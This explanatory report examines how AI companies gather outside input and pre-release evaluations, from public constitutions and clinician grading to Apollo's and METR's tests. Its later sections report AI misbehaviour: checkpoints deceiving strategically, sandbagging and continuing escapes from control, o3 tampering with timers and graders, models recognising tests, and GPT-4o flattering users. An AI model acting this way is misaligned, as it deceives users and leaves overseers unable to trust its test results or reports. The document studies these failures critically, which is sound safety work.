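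Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, and on contentious topics it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes this as pointing towards a more democratic way of shaping AI.

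The experiment gives good evidence that a developer can train on public principles without making the model worse, but weaker evidence about why bias fell. The constitutions differed in many ways at once, so the improvement could have come from one principle, the general emphasis on impartiality, or the wording. *C3AI* also points out that nobody had yet measured how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

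*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, and can even produce the opposite problem, because the formula gives both groups the same weight whatever their size. If 90% of participants belonged to group A, the divisive statement in the table would have 90% support overall but still score 0.43 and lose to the shared statement with 68%. But a minority gets this protection only if its votes are distinctive enough for the software to put it in its own group. People with a rare disability who vote like everyone else on most subjects would be placed in a larger group, which could outvote them on the subject that matters most to them.

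Anthropic made the public model for research and did not adopt the whole public constitution for its products. In March 2024, however, Anthropic reported in its Claude 3 model card that it had added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution. The principle encourages respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published in February, OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes in a new version. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a larger attempt to turn public preferences into rules.

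About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but did not have to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests that a user might make, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers and explained their rankings, in their own language if they preferred. OpenAI chose requests on which reasonable people might disagree.

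To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its own GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They were most likely to disagree about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures participants' agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched the participants' partly because of that training rather than the Model Spec.

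OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. In one, a model searched the disagreements for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher was slower but caught things the automated method missed, including that participants would want models to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, but did not ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant.

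OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, sets out three of the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** a clarification about political content. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive material, provided it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording says that this covers material for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign.
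- **Not adopted:** more political content tailored to particular people. Many participants wanted it, but OpenAI thought the risk of large-scale individual targeting was too great.
- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it and OpenAI agreed in principle, but said that it needed more research and product work to introduce it responsibly.

OpenAI later returned to the same participants' responses in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to record why people preferred one answer to another. The participants had rated criteria for a good answer to each request and could add their own. When asked about a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued, for instance, they wanted the model to warn about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype. The published data covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

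Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria could predict people's choices among new answers. They asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching about three quarters of its comparisons.

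The shorter version of the data keeps up to four criteria for each request, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with each other. This is close to what the Polis score was meant to avoid. Ranking the two statements in the table above by average support would put the divisive one first, 70% to 68%. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also published the full set, where the conflicts remain visible.

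### Who picks the questions, and which answers count

The main objection to these consultations is that the company picks the questions and may ignore the public's answers. Anthropic's project gave the public more say over the questions than OpenAI's did. Participants could raise subjects nobody at the company had thought of, although the researchers moderated the statements and decided how many to keep. OpenAI's participants could criticise the answers they were shown, but could not add a request about something the company had left out.

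Even the criteria that participants wrote themselves counted for less in the fuller CoVal score, which multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore has twice the weight of one with the same average from a single rater. Participants didn't see the criteria that others had added, so each of these was rated only by the person who wrote it. There are good statistical reasons to trust one person's rating less, but it would have been fairer to show the new criteria to other participants.

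Public input had the most influence where the company already agreed with it or had little to lose by adopting it. Anthropic took one principle from a constitution that the public had helped to write. OpenAI adopted a clarification that fitted its existing rules, but held back two requests that would have made its models more permissive. When it reported these decisions, it also said that it was less likely to change the Model Spec's most authoritative rules.

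OpenAI still has a strong reason for refusing tailored political content. One persuasive message may look harmless, but millions, each adapted to its reader, could distort an election. Because OpenAI designed the study so that participants judged one conversation at a time, they could not weigh a danger that appears only at scale. The company then set their preference aside partly because of that danger. A better study would have described the risk and asked participants again. OpenAI lists the lack of such trade-offs among the study's limitations, giving the example of people who judged erotica without considering children's safety.

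The objection is right about who holds the power, but wrong if it means that the answers had no effect. Both companies changed something, and OpenAI also published its refusals, its reasons and the participants' responses, so anyone who thinks it misread the public can check the data.

### Religious scholars and ethicists in 2026

Much less can be checked about Anthropic's 2026 consultations with religious thinkers. In the spring, the company invited 15 Catholic and Protestant representatives, along with academics, to a two-day meeting in San Francisco, according to InfoCom's *Συμβουλευτική υποστήριξη από χριστιανούς ηγέτες ζήτησε η Anthropic* (2026). They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, and whether Claude could be a "child of God". The company planned further meetings with people from other religious and philosophical traditions.

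Anthropic and OpenAI later joined a round table in New York with Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and Mormon representatives. In May, Turkmenistan Live's *Anthropic обсудила этику ИИ с представителями мировых религий* (2026) reported that the companies had not published any specific recommendations from the meetings.

Some of the scholars were commenting on an existing document, Claude's constitution. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches AI ethics at Ben Gurion University in Israel, attended a meeting with Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah in April. He told The Indian Express that the company wanted different traditions' views on the constitution (*Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*). Anthropic had published the current 84-page version in January, so the scholars could influence only a later one.

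The Indian Express, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic also wanted participants to consider seriously whether AI systems might be conscious and deserve moral consideration. This makes the exercise harder to assess as feedback, because the company was trying to influence the people whose advice it wanted. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, accepted that the meetings were partly an attempt to understand a technology that seems human-like, but also described religious language about AI as "rhetoric in the service of their business".

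Anthropic has sensible reasons to hold such conversations in private. A priest may speak more openly about suicide or doubt when the conversation won't be published, and asking a thousand members of the public to rank chatbot answers would not produce the same advice. Anthropic could protect that openness and still publish an unattributed list of the main suggestions, with its response to each. As of May, it had not disclosed how the consultations might affect Claude.

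## Testers and advisers who warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's effect on users

OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But in April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some people who tried the update before its release had noticed that something was wrong.

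### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It published a brief explanation that week and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), on May 2. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

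The update combined several changes that had each looked useful on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can push a model towards flattery.

OpenAI had several checks that might have caught the new version's sycophancy. Automated tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness produced generally good results. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version liked it. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although Anthropic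 had developed a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

In the remaining check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experts talked to the model and judged how it behaved. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. Their impression conflicted with the favourable numbers, and OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it.

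The test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether they liked it. A model that had learned to flatter would pass. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were also more likely to return to this version daily, as one would expect with either a useful chatbot or a flattering one. The experts' impression was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on tests for problems someone had already anticipated.

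The testers were OpenAI employees. The company calls them "internal experts" and experienced model designers, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify them as the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI used outside red teams for frontier models and risky new product features, but it mentions none for this update. The employees presumably had easier access to the decision-makers than outsiders would have had, but the decision still went against them.

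It is less certain how clear their warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, though the employees' account makes the release harder to defend.

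OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. None of these promises gave outside experts a say in approving updates.

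The withdrawal also did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and OpenAI restored one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

Outside testers gave OpenAI an earlier hint about people's attachment to ChatGPT. In 2024, red teamers who tried a new voice feature thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to survey more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people. The voice made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show whether heavy use harmed people or whether people who were already struggling used ChatGPT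 more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that OpenAI set aside for months an idea from the study to remind users to take breaks, and that some employees thought the study was too small.

### Clinicians who wrote and graded answers

Later in 2025, OpenAI asked outside clinicians for help with conversations about mental health. It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

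OpenAI had already built a Global Physician Network for its work on health. According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), more than 90 of its members had contributed to mental health research by September. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that by late October more than 170 of the network's nearly 300 members had contributed. These members wrote ideal answers, rated answers from different models and commented on the general approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and then trained the model to follow the guides.

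OpenAI's headline claim was that ChatGPT now gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of these guides. That is the company's own estimate from live conversations. It also ran automated tests on difficult conversations, and clinicians graded more than 1,800 answers. The reductions in poor answers varied considerably:

| | Live conversations (OpenAI's estimate) | Automated tests | Clinicians' grades |
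|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Previous GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The middle column is calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published. For example, the pass rate in the automated test on psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%.

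The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI built new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model will tend to beat an old one on them. The live estimate has a different weakness because OpenAI wrote the guides, trained the model on them and then measured how well it followed them. The clinicians' grades are the best evidence of the three, and they show the smallest gains in every category. A 39% reduction means that for every 100 poor answers from GPT-4o, the new model gave 61.

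Even the clinicians often disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable, agreeing only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were bad and two clinicians randomly labelled half of them bad, they would agree 50% of the time. On that assumption, the actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. OpenAI calls the graders independent, but they belonged to the same network that wrote the ideal answers and advised on the approach. The company doesn't say whether the same people did both, or whether graders knew which model had written an answer.

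Tests from outside the network support the claim that the model improved. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a child safety nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in its own test of long conversations about self-harm and suicide. The results may differ because the two tests used different conversations.

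A year later, Common Sense Media was much harsher about ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for younger users. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the group judged the product an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that guardrails the product was supposed to include did not work as promised.

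### The Expert Council and adult mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced the members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, who included psychologists, researchers on technology and mental health, and a former pediatrician. The council's job is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). It has no veto, and the company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* that the council lacked a suicide prevention specialist.

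The council had some influence on protective features. Before formally launching it, OpenAI asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their advice shaped the tone of those messages. It also credits the council and the physician network with informing Trusted Contact, a feature that can notify someone close to a user in a serious safety situation.

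The council had a harder task with adult mode because it was advising against something the company wanted to launch. OpenAI had banned erotica since 2021. Only hours after the company unveiled the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", and many participants in the company's public consultation on the Model Spec had wanted the same thing.

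The main account of the council's response is a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Members had already expressed strong reservations when OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway. At a meeting in January 2026, they were unanimous and furious. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder wrote in its summary that the council voted against the plan, but the Journal's account describes no formal vote.

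OpenAI planned to allow erotic text in ChatGPT but no erotic images, voice or video. Its age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given up to 12 million of them access to erotic text. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. It also said that it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and had a plan to monitor long-term effects.

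OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March, saying that other products took priority, and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. It wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

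The council got the outcome it wanted, but it's unclear how much it contributed. The Star reports that employees questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and that investors saw little commercial gain for the risk to the company's reputation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, OpenAI also had trouble training models to write erotica while excluding illegal content. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* links the decision to a shift towards business products. None of these reports credits the council, but its advice may have had some effect, since the research OpenAI asked for addresses one of the council's main worries.

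### When a warning should delay a release

A company that hears "this feels off" from a tester has little evidence for deciding whether to delay, but it can still weigh the risks. If *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *H* the harm that a delay would then prevent and *D* the loss from delaying, the delay is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *D*. If *H* is 20 times *D*, for example, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the tester is right is above 5%.

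By this standard, OpenAI should have delayed the GPT-4o update. It considered the change too subtle to announce, so waiting a week would have done it little harm, while the update was going to hundreds of millions of people. Staff could also have used the week to test for sycophancy. Without a plan for what to find out during a delay, the company would face the same decision later with the same evidence.

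The main argument for releasing anyway is that real use reveals problems that testing misses. Users spotted the flattery within two days, and OpenAI could reverse it quickly. But emotional dependence can take months to develop, and when the update came out the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Being able to withdraw a release quickly offers little protection if nobody is checking for the harm. The case for waiting was therefore stronger for adult mode than for the April update, even though the council had no test results to show.

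David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. It did so in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). This is real progress on the promise to let bad behaviour block a release. But the evidence came from staff and included measured failures, so this case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a release because of an expert's hunch.

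Letting any single tester block a release would be a mistake, mainly because of false alarms. Suppose 20 people test a good update and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting to it. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring three objections would cut that to about 8%, but then a correct objection from the team's only psychiatrist wouldn't be enough to block a release.

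Delaying an update can also hurt users, because they keep using the old model in the meantime. The clinicians who graded answers from OpenAI's models disagreed about a quarter of the time. If any one of them could have blocked the October 2025 update, people in distress might have kept getting the old model's worse answers. A veto would also give the company a reason to choose testers who rarely object.

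A better rule would let any tester trigger a short hold and require a written answer from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. A longer delay would need either a test result or agreement from other testers with relevant expertise. For the GPT-4o update, the short hold and written answer would probably have been enough, because the people with doubts worked for OpenAI and could have explained in an afternoon what felt wrong.

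## Pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4 and o3

The doubts about the GPT-4o update came from OpenAI employees. In the same spring of 2025, two outside evaluators found problems in unreleased models. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy the version of Claude Opus 4 it had tested, and METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's tasks. Anthropic released a later version of Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released o3, and both companies published the evaluators' findings.

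### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its safety assessment. Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and tested how readily the model would deceive or sabotage the people it worked for, and how well it could do so. In such tests, the evaluator gives the model a goal and puts it in a situation where deception would help.

Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the system card. Apollo found that the checkpoint used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes continued the deception when asked follow-up questions. The checkpoint could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. But it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems, and Apollo thought its attempts to undermine its developers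 would probably have failed.

Apollo objected to how often the checkpoint deceived and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally", though it did not think the deception could cause a catastrophe. The advice against internal deployment mattered too, because staff may start using a model well before the public does. Anthropic did not address that part of the advice in its published reply.

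Anthropic's staff had already noticed similar behaviour. They attributed most of it to the early checkpoint's more general tendency to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to judge the risk in real use. It still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, highly concerning.

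While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training, because it didn't think the omission was the only cause. In one set of its own tests, the system prompt asked the model to deceive users, for example by selling sham medical products through an advice app. Early checkpoints complied almost every time. The final version complied much less often, at about the same rate as previous Claude models.

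This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the main fault. It is weaker evidence about the deception Apollo had measured, because Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied instead on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, and believed that the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market. But Anthropic thought that obedience to bad prompts explained most, not all, of Apollo's findings. Repeating the tests would have shown how much of the other deception remained. Another fix came too late in training to work well, and the final model would still generally continue an escape from Anthropic's control once it believed it had begun one.

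A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* liked the system card overall but called not bringing Apollo back "a strange choice". *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* adds a practical reason for a second assessment, which is that auditors who keep finding obvious faults have little time to look for subtle ones and may blame an obvious fault for behaviour that has another cause.

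Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice. It released the full system card with the model, at a time when Google and OpenAI faced criticism for late or missing ones (Fortune, 2025).

### METR's test of o3

OpenAI (2025) published its system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on April 16, about a month before Anthropic's release. In the card, OpenAI summarizes METR's report. METR, like Apollo, had tested earlier checkpoints. OpenAI says METR's work took 15 days, while the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes METR's figure of three weeks.

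METR estimated that o3 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. This was better than any other public model and above METR's projection from earlier trends. METR also found o3 reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. When asked to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time.

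OpenAI gave the overall rate as roughly 1% of attempts, but the rate varied widely between tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a programming task in which o3 replaced the grader with one that always awarded a perfect score. In a large set of software tasks, METR counted 8 gamed runs out of 1,087, all in two tasks. In a smaller set of AI research tasks, o3 gamed 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. One of those tasks asked for a faster program, and o3 computed the answer in advance in all 21 runs.

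METR gave a score of zero to runs in which o3 cheated successfully. Counting them as successes would have overestimated the model's ability. It is harder to catch the opposite error, underestimating a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but thought it might not be visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. METR also had only a subset of OpenAI's own test results.

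METR concluded that its results did not indicate a significant catastrophic risk from o3. Apollo, which also tested o3, thought catastrophic harm from deception was unlikely but warned of smaller harms. For example, the model might mislead a user about its mistake and leave them with faulty code.

METR added that outsiders can give only limited assurance about a model's safety by testing it once it is fully trained. The model may sandbag (deliberately underperform), evaluators may fail to bring out its full ability, and testing at the end leaves little chance to study how a problem developed. The Decoder quoted METR as saying that pre-release capability testing is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". METR suggested testing models during development, checking specifically for sandbagging, and allowing for abilities that the tests missed.

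OpenAI included METR's warning in its summary without disputing it. Its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the company's own tests and decided that o3 was below the "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also pointed to new safety filters, monitoring for biological hazards and better content moderation. These measures make it harder for users to misuse the model, but they do little to address METR's concern that a model's test results might not reflect what it can do.

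With GPT-5, four months later, METR got more of the evidence it had lacked. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether anything could have made the results misleading increased METR's confidence. OpenAI didn't have to give METR any of this, but sharing it was a better response to the o3 report than a list of filters.

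### How long evaluators get

miclchen compiled public statements about access with the help of Claude and spot-checked them. Most of the following figures come from that list. They are not strictly comparable, because some count the days of access and others the days of work.

| Model | Release | Access or testing time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week for most of the work |
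| o3 | April 2025 | METR: 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute: less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute: 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute: 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which includes the longest period of access that some of them gave any evaluator. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported more than two weeks and at most three. It had given the institute the same answer for GPT-5, and had reported more than two weeks for o3 in an earlier survey. Other evaluators may get much less time. SecureBio, for example, had 8 days with GPT-5.5.

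OpenAI's longest access period barely changed in a year, although METR's estimate of the length of tasks its models could do rose from an hour and a half for o3 to about six hours for GPT-5.4. Longer tasks take longer to run and give evaluators more work to check for cheating. Three weeks of testing in 2026 therefore probably covered less of what a model could do than three weeks in 2025.

Other companies' figures do not show steady improvement either. Google reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but only two to three for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 without naming its testers. The index has no figure for Claude Opus 4.7. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks. All the 2026 periods given here are shorter than that, and SecureBio later got only four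 days with OpenAI's Astra.

Some companies disclosed no outside testing. Among the nine models in the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found named outside testers for those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no outside testing. The institute found no mention, for any of the nine models, of outside experts checking the company's own tests of dangerous abilities.

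OpenAI also told the institute that outside testing of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 finished after it had deployed each model widely inside the company. Meta said that testing of its Muse Spark model finished before wide internal deployment. OpenAI's timing would make advice like Apollo's much less useful, because a warning against internal use would come too late, although an evaluator could still warn against a public release.

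### When a model recognises the test

Extra time helps less if the model knows that it is being tested, because it may behave better during the test than it would afterwards. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can already tell the difference and change their behaviour.

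The more likely a model is to recognise a test, the weaker a good result is as evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model recognises a test with probability *r* and then behaves well. If it doesn't recognise the test, the test exposes it with probability *d*. The dangerous model therefore passes with probability 1 − *d*(1 − *r*). If safe models always pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 1 − *d*(1 − *r*).

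Take a test that works 90% of the time and a model that the evaluator thinks has a 20% chance of being dangerous:

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | About 2% |
| 50% | 55% | About 12% |
| 90% | 91% | About 19% |

In the case shown in the last row, the evaluator has learned almost nothing. Repeating the test thousands of times would not help if the model recognises it every time.

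In 2025, Anthropic searched 414 conversations from its automated audits of the final Claude Opus 4 for remarks suggesting evaluation awareness. In 5 of them, the model seemed to suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, made such remarks in 18 conversations. Anthropic said it could not yet tell whether the models behaved differently in real use than in tests.

By February 2026, counting such remarks was no longer enough. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Apollo received a first checkpoint of that model on January 24, 12 days before its release, and a second two days later. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Apollo could not get meaningful results because the model's evaluation awareness was too high. Apollo expected that the experiments it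 needed would take a significant amount of time, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted by miclchen. It therefore gave no formal assessment.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises Anthropic for treating this as a minor procedural matter. The criticism is fair, because Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 and now could not say whether that model's successor was safe. But Apollo was right to withhold a conclusion, because a list of passed tests would have told readers less, even if it had looked better in the system card.

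Anthropic also tried to measure the effect by altering the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They subtracted one recording from the other to get a pattern associated with being tested, then weakened this pattern and ran their safety tests again.

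When one such pattern was weakened, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more in the automated audits, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests. Weakening patterns unrelated to testing had a much smaller effect. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in three other tests, which looked for serious misconduct by a model acting on its own.

Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or suspicion might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In one contrived scenario, the researchers still found fairly high rates of unspoken awareness after weakening the pattern, so the reassuring results near zero may come from a model that knew it was being tested.

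Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is, as Anthropic suggested about Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4. A model told to pursue a goal at any cost, in a company with a made-up name, may just be acting out the role it was given. More realistic scenarios would make both good and bad results easier to believe, but they take time to build.

### The charge that testing gives developers cover

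Some people who worry about extreme risks from AI think that evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that a test reduces risk only if a bad result stops something, and evaluators have no power to stop a release. Meanwhile, testing by outside experts makes a developer look responsible. The critics also think the burden of proof should be on the developer to show that its work is safe, not on evaluators to show that a particular model is dangerous. They add that evaluators depend on developers for access and come from the same small professional circle, so they have reasons to keep quiet. They would rather spend the money and talent on campaigning for laws.

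Evaluators acknowledge some limits of their work. Apollo's published plan for how its work could reduce risk assumes that regulations will require outside audits and action after worrying results. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told 80,000 Hours that she would not describe METR's work up to then as meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to raise an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute says it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

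Supporters of outside evaluators argue that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour can persuade governments to act, and that a law requiring outside tests can only work if there are organisations able to run them. The European Union's code already calls for outside evaluation in many cases. Critics argue that evaluators have drawn people and money away from the campaign for stricter laws. This is possible, but hard to show from any single test.

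Neither of the two tests from 2025 stopped a release, and it is hard to show that Apollo's work even changed Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had found much the same behaviour itself. But Anthropic published Apollo's advice, which was probably the most damaging passage in the system card, and the press reported it. A developer that only wanted an endorsement would have left it out. The risk of false reassurance came later, when Anthropic described the fixes, because a reader could easily assume that Apollo had checked them.

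The criticism fits o3 better. METR based its conclusion about catastrophic risk on a few weeks' work with earlier checkpoints, and it lacked the evidence it thought necessary to detect sandbagging reliably. METR disclosed these limits, but a developer can quote the conclusion without mentioning them. The critics' point about the burden of proof also holds, since METR had not found a serious danger and OpenAI was free to go ahead.

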